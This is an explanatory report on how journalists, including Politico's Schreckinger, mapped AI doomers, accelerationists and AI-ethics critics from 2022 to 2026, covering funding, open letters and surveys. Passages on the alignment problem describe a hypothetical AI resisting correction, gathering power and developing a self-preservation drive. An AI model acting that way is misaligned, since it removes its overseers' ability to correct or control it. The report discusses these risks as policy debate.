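# Ben Schreckinger's Digital Future Daily and the map of AI doomers and accelerationists

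## Who is Ben Schreckinger, and which AI factions was Washington hearing from?

Ben Schreckinger is an American journalist who covers national politics for Politico, which has reported on government and lobbying since 2007. He wrote *The Bidens* (2021), a book about President Joe Biden's family, and contributed to Digital Future Daily, Politico's newsletter on how new technology affects politics and power. His edition of 15 May 2023 was titled "Inside the AI culture war". The next day Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified before a Senate panel. By then several groups with very different ideas about artificial intelligence were competing to tell the public, and in some cases Congress, what the technology would do.

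Schreckinger came to the subject from political reporting. According to Hachette Book Group's *Ben Schreckinger*, his publisher's short biography, he covered Donald Trump's rise as a campaign reporter for Politico, wrote for Politico Magazine, and was GQ's Washington correspondent before he became a national political correspondent at Politico. The biography doesn't mention a technology beat or the newsletter.

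Independent descriptions of Digital Future Daily are almost as thin. The best is on a speaker page for SXSW's March 2024 conference. *Derek Robertson* describes Schreckinger's colleague as covering "the intersection of emerging technology, politics, and Silicon Valley culture" for the newsletter. Speakers supply these descriptions themselves, so this is probably close to how the newsletter's staff saw it. Research for this report found no independent readership figure. Politico's best-known newsletter, Playbook, counted lobbyists, governors and senators among its readers, and federal agencies buy Politico subscriptions, so a readership in and around government is a fair guess. The text of Schreckinger's May 2023 edition was not available for this report, so the account below attributes no view of the factions to him and draws their aims from their own statements and from other observers.

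### What the factions feared and wanted

AI safety advocates are people who want action against severe harm from advanced AI, however likely they think catastrophe is. Their field long predates ChatGPT. In *Tech Strikes Back*, an early 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova traces it to two overlapping communities, the rationalists and effective altruism (EA). The rationalists met online to practise clear reasoning and overcome cognitive bias. EA, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, became a major source of money for work on AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to AI risk in 2005. Asparouhova writes that for most of the time since, wealthy technologists supported such work much as a financier might support the arts.

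The core worry is that people could lose control of AI. Developers cannot write down everything people care about in a form that a machine will follow exactly, so a system may pursue something slightly different from what they meant. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call this the alignment or control problem. In a weak system it is a nuisance that someone fixes, but a system more capable than its makers might resist the fix, and might gather power and resources because these help with almost any goal. Safety advocates and AI-ethics researchers both worry about the alignment problem, they write, but arguably one of the root differences between the two groups is how likely they think AI is to escape human control altogether.

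"Doomer" is a narrower word for people who think advanced AI may well destroy humanity, and Yudkowsky is the best-known of them. He wanted governments to do far more than inspect AI companies. In *nirit.weiss-blatt's Techdirt Profile*, Weiss-Blatt, a hostile critic, quotes his 2023 article in Time, in which he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The quotation is accurate, but the article proposes the strike as a means of enforcing an international ban on large training runs. MIRI has kept to that position. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) read a 2025 statement by the institute as a call for a coordinated international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, with an "off switch" in reserve.

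Many safety advocates do not fit that description. In 2025, for example, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was by then advising President Trump on AI, accused Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI-risk work with roots in effective altruism, of paying for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson responded by telling Fortune (2025) that AI had "enormous potential to accelerate science" and also posed risks that someone should manage. Opponents still use "doomer" for the whole community. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported its use by super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited sums) with backing from Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump. The label is not always an insult. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, uses it as the ordinary name for one side of an argument.

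Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few legal limits. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is the online movement that gave this wish a name and slogans. The name is a dig at effective altruism (EA). The movement began among pseudonymous engineers who talked late at night on Twitter's voice-chat service during the first part of the Covid pandemic. The most prominent of them called himself Beff Jezos. By his own account, he had trained as a theoretical physicist and spent three years on machine learning at a large technology company before leaving in disgust. He then took out a personal loan to start his own firm and bought $100,000 worth of processors. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a Twitter voice chat that March, he recalls that the group bonded by "ripping on EAs and AI safety", whose adherents he saw as trying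 to control everyone else's lives.

The founders of e/acc mostly asked government to leave them alone, so their policy demands are harder to pin down. Asparouhova describes a change of mood among people who build things, without a policy programme. The founders did not deny every risk. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, wrote that he valued alignment research as "reliability engineering" and that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". In an informal Twitter poll, the movement's followers split about evenly between left and right.

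E/acc is different from companies' ordinary reluctance to be regulated. A start-up may oppose a licensing rule because it cannot afford the lawyers, without holding any theory of civilisation. Bristow and colleagues therefore list e/acc separately from Big Tech, venture capital, libertarians and the open-source community, whose members publish their code or models for others to use. The founders of e/acc despised Big Tech, which Jezos thought rewarded status-seekers over builders. Some of the largest AI companies were also inviting regulation. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent problems, though sceptics suspected him of hoping for rules that would suit OpenAI. Smaller firms went to Washington too, for ordinary lobbying that did not depend on e/acc. Asparouhova mentions Amjad Masad of Replit, who went to show officials the practical benefits of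 AI, and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, who argued for openness and for spreading power over the technology more widely.

AI-ethics critics put present harms first, including biased decisions about jobs or credit, surveillance, and the treatment of the workers behind AI products. The best-known critics included Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender. Oldenburg and Papyshev interpret DAIR's 2022 research philosophy as wanting technology to be accountable to marginalised communities and insisting that people may refuse a harmful system even when engineers can build it. Many of these critics thought talk of extinction rested on industry hype and distracted regulators from companies already doing damage.

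Their requests to government were often the most concrete. The AI Now Institute, a research group in this camp, used its 2023 report to press lawmakers to address the concentration of power in AI development and hold companies accountable for their algorithms. *Don't Look Up!* (Jones, 2023) says that the report also pointed lawmakers to legal tools they already had, and that the institute joined some 50 experts in asking the European Union not to exempt general-purpose AI from its AI Act. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that some scholars in this camp consider the harms so deeply embedded that reform is futile, but AI Now did not take that view.

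### From the first e/acc posts to Altman's return

In May 2022 Jezos announced effective accelerationism on Twitter, in a post he later admitted was partly a joke. Many of his readers asked what it meant. The AI-ethics critic Gebru noticed the movement from the start and called its adherents "absolutely bonkers". In July Jezos and Bayeslord set out some theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They wrote that life arose from a thermodynamic process in which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings, and argued from this that civilisation should keep growing. None of this reached far beyond technology circles in 2022, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. By March 2023 the founders were sharing a conversation with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, known on Twitter as "pmarca". In a Twitter discussion that month, the musician Grimes warned them that they were frightening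 people at non-profits into agitating for regulation, and added that "powerful people are watching this".

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the pause letter at the end of that month. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. It also asked for new systems of auditing, certification and monitoring. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that research in general could continue, as could the use of products already on the market. Critics sometimes mistook the letter for a demand to stop AI altogether.

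The letter drew news coverage for its prominent signatories. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early on, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The number later passed 30,000. For other scientists, perhaps the most important signature was that of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, repeats the letter's warning of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. The letter gave AI safety advocates a specific request that legislators could accept or reject. Jones reported that members of the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee discussed it with expert witnesses at a hearing on AI in defence, and that twelve members of the European Parliament responded with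 a call for rules on the large models that underlie many AI products. Jones was writing for the letter's sponsor and had an interest in stressing its influence, but the Senate hearing is on the public record.

The same letter raised the profile of the AI-ethics critics. Within days, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors on an earlier paper about the dangers of large language models published a reply through DAIR. They and other researchers complained that the signatories were dwelling on speculative dangers while companies caused real ones. In the news that spring, the two groups appeared mainly as opponents, although both wanted AI companies under firmer control.

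On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories differed from those of the March letter. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, pointed out that neither Musk, Wozniak nor anyone from Meta had signed, while Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic all had. Altman had faulted the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new statement did not propose a pause or any other policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that a longer text would have given people small details to object to.

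Meyer suspected that the lack of detail attracted the executives because they could advertise the power of their products without promising to limit anything. That seems a fair reading of the incentives, though it doesn't fit Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, who had left Google the month before and was free to criticise it. Now that people running the leading laboratories were publicly warning of extinction, the fear became much harder to dismiss as the hobby of an internet subculture. Bender objected again, asking for attention to "real harms" and not to Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films.

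Accelerationists had no comparable document until the autumn. Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World" in June and followed it in October with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which is about 5,200 words long. He held that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology could solve any material problem. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that he often dismissed critics as "Luddites" or "communists". The manifesto gave accelerationism a famous, wealthy spokesman who used his own name. It also made the movement harder to tell from the industry because Andreessen, even if he believed every word, invested in technology companies and stood to gain if governments left them alone.

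OpenAI's board removed Altman on 17 November 2023. The board's reasons were not public, but within hours people on Twitter were blaming the doomers. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" the next day (Lichtenberg, 2023, *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*), and Jezos advised founders to choose boards friendly to e/acc over boards inclined to EA. Altman was back as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. Many people first heard of safety advocates as the group supposedly behind a failed coup. In December, Forbes revealed against Jezos's wishes that he was Guillaume Verdon.

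## How did Schreckinger and other reporters map the factions?

Research for this report found only one edition by Schreckinger on the AI factions, "Inside the AI culture war", and none on accelerationists. This report does not draw on that edition's text, so it does not establish how many camps he counted, what he called them or which he took more seriously.

A search for secondhand accounts of the edition found no writer, scholar or interviewee who cites, describes or responds to it. Bristow and colleagues, who collected a good deal of journalism on the subject, cite Politico articles by Brendan Bordelon and Laurie Clarke but name none by Schreckinger. They withheld seven references to protect individuals, so his work could be among them. Politico interviewed the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury in July 2023. The Berkman Klein Center (2023), the Harvard institute where she was a fellow, quotes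 her surprise at "how ahistorical tech can be", but its notice names neither the interviewer nor the newsletter, so it isn't evidence about Schreckinger.

His title is also a poor guide, because writers used "culture war" for different disputes that year. Later in May, *The coming AI 'culture war'* (Law, 2023) used it for a dispute about how to release AI models. Some researchers wanted to keep a model behind a controlled interface to watch for misuse. Others wanted to publish its weights, the numbers that make it work, with few or no controls. Law's example was the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose release had led Representative Anna Eshoo to ask the White House for action, possibly including export controls. People could take part in that dispute without having a view on human extinction. By December, Axios's *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* was applying the phrase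 to effective altruism and e/acc.

### Three extremes in June, two camps by November

Reporters began sorting people into factions within days of the pause letter. On 31 March, Albergotti (2023) opened Semafor's technology newsletter by reporting that AI's potential harms were creating factions, and complained that the discussion was confusing and sometimes alarmist.

The fullest early map came on 7 June, when Meyer (2023), in the Fortune article *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, counted at least three extreme positions. The first was held by people who feared extinction and who, he thought, dominated public discussion. The second was held by Andreessen, whose essay had appeared the day before and who wanted everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can". The third was held by Meredith Whittaker, a former Google AI researcher who ran the Signal Foundation and whom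 Meyer had just heard speak in Berlin. She described the AI boom as a continuation of Big Tech's assault on people's rights, with underpaid workers labelling the data and surveillance spreading. When Meyer asked whether AI had any good uses, she replied that there were a billion hypothetical ones, but that all of them would first require companies to have different incentives.

Meyer also noticed that these people agreed on some unexpected points. Andreessen and Whittaker both thought the extinction warnings had no scientific basis. Like many critics of Big Tech, Andreessen also suspected that the proposed regulation could create a cartel of government-approved AI companies. Meyer concluded that policymakers would have found an ordinary two-sided dispute easier to follow, and he invited readers to email him if they knew of more extremes.

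Altman's dismissal in November gave reporters a two-sided quarrel. *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*, in The Economist, describes "doomers", who want stricter rules because they fear AI could end humanity, and "boomers", who play down that fear and want faster progress. The article also offers a commercial explanation. Doomers tended to be well-funded early leaders with proprietary models, while boomers were more often smaller firms trying to catch up. Boomers liked open-source software, perhaps because it let them start near the frontier for little money. If so, a rule that burdens open models protects the companies already ahead. The Economist conceded that this pattern didn't fit Meta, which was rich and gave its models away, or Apple, which avoided the term "AI" altogether.

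That explanation works better for companies than for people. Hinton had given up a job at Google, and Yudkowsky had no model to sell. The Economist pointed out that no company behind the May statement on extinction had paused its own work. A firm might behave that way because it wanted rules to hold back its competitors, or because it sincerely feared the technology but expected its rivals to continue even if it paused.

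In *A tale of two camps*, written for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) placed the two factions inside OpenAI. She took this division from Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic: techno-optimists eager to sell products quickly, and colleagues who thought AI might threaten humanity's existence. She ended by asking for research that did minimal harm to workers, the environment and society. AI-ethics critics had been asking for much the same thing, but neither of her camps represents that position.

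Ten days later, Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) described two schools of thought and put Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Meta, at the head of the "accelerationists". The Economist had put Andreessen at their head and listed LeCun as a sympathiser. The two articles could leave a reader unsure whether the term meant people who wanted faster AI development, like the financier Andreessen, or people who thought fellow scientists exaggerated the danger, like LeCun.

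Axios covered only investors. Andreessen's firm had just announced that it would donate to members of Congress who shared its enthusiasm for technology, and its co-founder Ben Horowitz called the partners "one-issue voters". Other venture firms had backed voluntary AI guidelines, to which Andreessen replied "Absolutely not." Unlike the other maps, the Axios one came with a warning: "They're all venture capitalists." Their incentives were closer than the feud suggested, and a public stance on AI also helped them advertise to founders.

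In a January 2024 Prospect essay on two warring visions of AI, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman traced both doomers and accelerationists to what Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping schools of thought that include transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Like Gebru and Torres, he has a low opinion of these schools. He wanted attention on harms from systems already in use. As an example, he cited a finding by the Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI that patents, Wikipedia and English-language newspapers were among the most important sources in a large collection of web text used to train AI, so models were learning mostly from rich countries. The writer Cory Doctorow had made a similar complaint in *The real AI fight* (2023), where he described the two movements as "in vigorous agreement about something genuinely stupid".

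| Map | Prompt | Camps | AI-ethics critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer, 7 June 2023 | Whittaker's talk and Andreessen's essay | At least three: people who fear extinction, Andreessen, Whittaker | A full camp |
| The Economist, November 2023 | Altman's dismissal | Two: doomers and boomers, with some firms in neither | Absent |
| Goudarzi, 20 November 2023 | Altman's dismissal and return | Two, inside OpenAI: techno-optimists and people who fear existential risk | No camp, though the article ends on their concerns |
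| Columbia Journalism Review, 30 November 2023 | Altman's dismissal and return | Two: people who fear catastrophe and accelerationists | Absent |
| Axios, 16 December 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz's political donations | Two, among investors: effective altruism and e/acc | No camp; bias comes under "safety" |
| Zuckerman in Prospect, January 2024 | The OpenAI affair | Two: doomers and accelerationists | The author's own position, outside both camps |

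The event that prompted each map largely explains who is on it. Meyer had just listened to an AI-ethics critic. The OpenAI story was about a boardroom where no prominent AI-ethics critic had a seat. Researchers who looked back on the same year often drew a different pair. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a research community split between AI ethics and AI safety, with alignment sometimes counted as a third camp and accelerationists playing no part in the division. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, puts ethics, safety and accelerationists on one map, because he thinks nobody can fully understand the quarrel between the first two without the third. He says his own sympathies lie mostly with safety. So "the two sides of the AI debate" could mean one pair of groups in April 2023 and another by December.

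### Bordelon's reporting on who paid the advisers

Brendan Bordelon, Schreckinger's colleague at Politico, mapped some of the same people by their funding. He published "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington" in October 2023 and an article on lobbying by "AI doomsayers" in February 2024. These articles are separate from Schreckinger's newsletter and are not evidence of what Schreckinger thought.

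Lazzaro (2023) summarised the October article for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young), and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and on two congressional committees involved in AI rules.

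The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay fellows who work in Congress or the federal government. Many of Politico's sources still called it a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics also feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. Lazzaro noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. A dozen or so salaries would be a small fraction of that, although a fellow in a senator's office may see drafts that lobbyists don't.

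Effective altruists who discussed the article online thought it held criticism of them to a lower standard than their defence. They complained that it quoted a critic who asked what basis the warnings about AI had, when the movement had published long arguments on that question. They also objected to its treatment of licensing. Open Philanthropy's side had argued that rules for the most powerful models would mainly burden rich companies such as OpenAI and spare start-ups. The objectors thought the article dismissed this argument by reporting that many experts disagreed, without giving their reasons. But some participants thought the conflict-of-interest charge was perfectly reasonable, and one said that the movement's influence on Congress was simply a fact. Another guessed, with about 70 per cent confidence, that a fair comparison with other industries would make the fellowships look no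 worse than usual.

Outside the movement, Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) called Bordelon's article important and under-noticed, but complained that it tried to do too many things at once. The blog attributed this partly to the subject, since many of the people involved held several roles and belonged to more than one influence group.

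The reporting is strongest on where the fellows were placed, which anyone can check office by office, and weaker on what they changed. Blumenthal's committee had recently unveiled a plan to license AI developers, but Altman had urged regulation before Blumenthal's subcommittee in May, so the senator could have got the idea without a fellow. Some evidence also counts against the fear that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms. Häggström cites an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the open letters of spring 2023. He also cites an experiment by Daniel Friedrich in which people who first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on AI ethics. Häggström calls these results preliminary, and neither directly addresses the critics' worry, which was about how a Senate office divides its time.

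### What a policy reader gains from a map of camps

A newsletter for officials can cover AI without sorting people into camps. Axios (2023) arranged its report on the Senate hearing of 16 May by theme, beginning with senators' regret that they had failed to regulate social media. It included disproportionate harm to marginalised groups among the dangers lawmakers already recognised, along with disinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies. The report therefore covered the concerns of AI-ethics critics, whether or not anyone counted those critics as a faction.

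A map of the factions is more useful than a list of issues to a Senate aide who wants to know who is about to lobby the office. Suppose the aide is working on a licence for developers of very large models. The maps of late 2023 suggest that safety groups and some leading laboratories would support it, and that open-source developers and the investors behind smaller firms would oppose it. They also suggest what each might gain. Bordelon's reporting suggests that one of the interested parties may also be paying one of the aide's colleagues. The senator could learn from Andreessen Horowitz's announcement where campaign money might come from.

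Reporters have kept tracing the funding since. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces Humans First, an AI campaign with an audience among Trump's supporters, to a project set up by the Center for AI Safety with early funding from Open Philanthropy. A Republican office would want to know that before endorsing the campaign, even though the funding has no bearing on whether the campaign is right about AI. People also use this kind of information to attack their opponents. When David Sacks attacked the movement's "propaganda money" in 2025, Fortune reminded readers that he had long argued for leaving the industry unregulated, usually as a way to beat China.

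In September 2026 two writers drew opposite lessons from the Democrats' ties to the AI industry. Goldstein (2026), in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*, reported that members of the party's AI commission had received outsized support that seemed intended to shape its policy. Three days later Doescher (2026), in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, accused Democrats of following the heads of the leading laboratories, who by then were asking Washington to regulate and slow the industry.

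## What did the map of doomers and accelerationists simplify or leave out?

The reporters who sorted people into doomers and accelerationists were describing a real disagreement. Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about almost everything a government might do about AI, and each has followers. The two labels fit people outside those camps less well.

### Why people signed the pause letter

In the spring of 2023, signing the pause letter seemed a fair test of whether someone was a doomer. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked signatories why they had signed for *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course. They wrote to the first hundred whose email addresses were public and to nearly all the early signatories from MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

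Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". He signed anyway because he saw the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but expected its famous signatories to attract attention.

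Many of their worries were about the present. Several talked about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry that Kenyan content moderators earned a tiny fraction of a Meta employee's salary and got no psychological support. Gebru, who attacked the letter within days, might have made the same complaint. James Koppel, a software researcher, did fear extinction, and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't want OpenAI to stop its work.

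A sample of 37 can't show what most signatories thought, and people with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves. But it is enough to show that a signature was a poor guide to belief. Vardi's name added weight to the call for a pause whatever he thought of the text, but signatories' motives matter once someone drafts a bill. The interviewees all wanted some regulation, but Perilli mainly wanted outsiders to be able to inspect training data and methods, while Vardi and two others raised the possibility of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

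Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for about three days during Altman's absence, also fits the map poorly. Waite (2023), in *Doomer vs Accelerationist*, quotes a post from that August in which Shear called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build AI with human-level general abilities. The two camps were fighting about that exception, so a reporter could reasonably have labeled him a doomer, but readers who took the label to mean he was wary of technology in general would have been wrong.

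People also changed positions on the map. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen quotes a young Yudkowsky arguing in 1998 for reaching the Singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, as fast as possible. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Elon Musk signed the pause letter in 2023. After Trump returned to office, Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* listed Musk with Andreessen and Thiel among the libertarian technologists of the American right. In September 2026 Musk was calling for a slowdown again.

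Safety advocates disagree about Anthropic. Former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously. According to Justen, people close to Yudkowsky tend to see Anthropic as hypocritical for building the technology it warns about. People close to Open Philanthropy more often hope that a cautious company at the front of the field can do the necessary research and push its rivals to behave better. Justen discloses working for a journalism organisation that Open Philanthropy, now renamed Coefficient Giving, helps to fund. A map with one doomer camp hides this disagreement, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust Anthropic's advice on regulation.

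### How many AI researchers expect catastrophe?

Yglesias (2024) complained in *What the AI debate is really about* that, outside a handful of internet personalities, relatively few people who raise safety concerns say that humanity is doomed. He pointed out that an unregulated electricity market would also kill people, but nobody calls the supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". He also thinks that most opponents of the doomers are not especially optimistic about AI. They doubt that superintelligence is coming and see AI as the latest turn of Silicon Valley's hype cycle, which some of them enjoy and others hate.

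Surveys of AI researchers give his first claim some support. In the best-known, from 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. A 5 per cent chance is far from a prediction of doom, but it is high for a technology that companies were already installing in offices.

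The same work reports much higher answers from the audience at a public event at Harvard, whose mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5 per cent. These people had chosen to attend, and the question was worded slightly differently, so they can't represent safety advocates in general. But among people with a strong interest in the subject, very high estimates may be more common than Yglesias suggests.

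Some researchers distrust surveys that ask AI experts about catastrophic risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents perform a careful risk analysis before they answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's method, saying that people underrate it because of misunderstandings. Even a perfect sample wouldn't settle Dietterich's objection, because experts in training neural networks may have no special skill at forecasting the end of civilisation.

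In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than to make forecasts. Only 3 per cent of the 3,718 answers named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). This doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put a 5 per cent chance on extinction and still worry most about misinformation. Another 4 per cent of answers fell into a separate category for alignment and control, the central concern of AI safety.

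The favourite subjects of AI-ethics critics did not dominate either, with bias at 4.5 per cent and privacy at 4 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity or the internet. The evidence is limited because the team emailed 99,516 people but used only 4,260 responses, and because the answers date from June and July 2024, before two more years of rapid progress. Still, the view that may be most common among researchers had no camp of its own on the press maps. Justen also leaves it off his list of tribes, because nobody organises conferences or lobbies politicians on its behalf. A map of camps shows who has organised, which can be very different from what most people in the field think.

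The two-sided map gets some support from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that the catastrophic risks were overstated, and they wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Respondents in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and favoured more caution.

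So the disagreement is partly two-sided, but the sides don't match the labels. Field's first group seems much closer to Yglesias's sceptics, who expect a useful machine, than to Beff Jezos, who wanted AI to carry intelligence to the stars. The two groups also agreed on more than the feud suggests. Of all respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. About 63 per cent knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to seek power, and the least concerned respondents tended to know least about such ideas. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, so the percentages are rough.

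### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Most of the two-camp maps left out AI-ethics critics. Émile Torres, who co-invented the TESCREAL label, thinks this omission hid how much the two camps had in common. In the Truthdig article *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres asks readers to imagine a map of ideologies five feet square. Effective altruism and e/acc would be about an inch apart, and AI ethics would be about three feet from both.

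The argument rests on what the two movements want in the very long run. Torres limits the comparison to longtermists, the effective altruists who give great weight to the far future, and excludes those who work on poverty or animal welfare. Leading longtermists and Guillaume Verdon, the man behind Beff Jezos, hope that humanity or its successors will settle space and that civilisation will become enormous. Both movements are open to a future in which machines replace biological people, and both fear stagnation. Verdon said that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things". They disagree about the danger on the way, since Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at zero or nearly zero, while longtermists think it is high enough to justify regulation.

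Torres makes a good case about the movements' leading thinkers, but it doesn't apply to Winfield or Vardi, who signed the pause letter without any interest in colonising the galaxy. It is also of limited use to a legislator, because the bills in Congress are about AI companies rather than the long-term future of the cosmos. Torres agrees that longtermists and accelerationists want opposite things from government.

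Lennard (2026) revived the more practical complaint about distraction in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept in September 2026 after Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all called for AI development to slow down. She declined to guess whether they were sincere, but argued that either way existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But if people were organising against present harms while executives warned of extinction, the warnings had not distracted them much, although the opposition might have been stronger without the warnings.

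Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. One experiment included British participants as well as Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter. The table shows the effect of reading about extinction compared with reading nothing.

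| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant after adjustment |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42, adjusted p = 0.051 | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant after adjustment | +0.07, not significant |

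If the headlines had distracted people from AI's immediate harms, ratings for those harms should have fallen. They fell only in Study 2, where participants rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and it did not recur in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants compared with 3,000 in each of the other studies. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

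This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that frightened readers forget about biased algorithms. But like the studies Häggström cites, it doesn't show what happens inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the experiments alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave out documented harms. Testing that argument would require following budgets and committee calendars over several years.

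### The coalitions of 2025 and 2026

The press maps of 2023 showed researchers, founders and investors. They included little about political parties and almost nothing about voters, who have since become harder to ignore.

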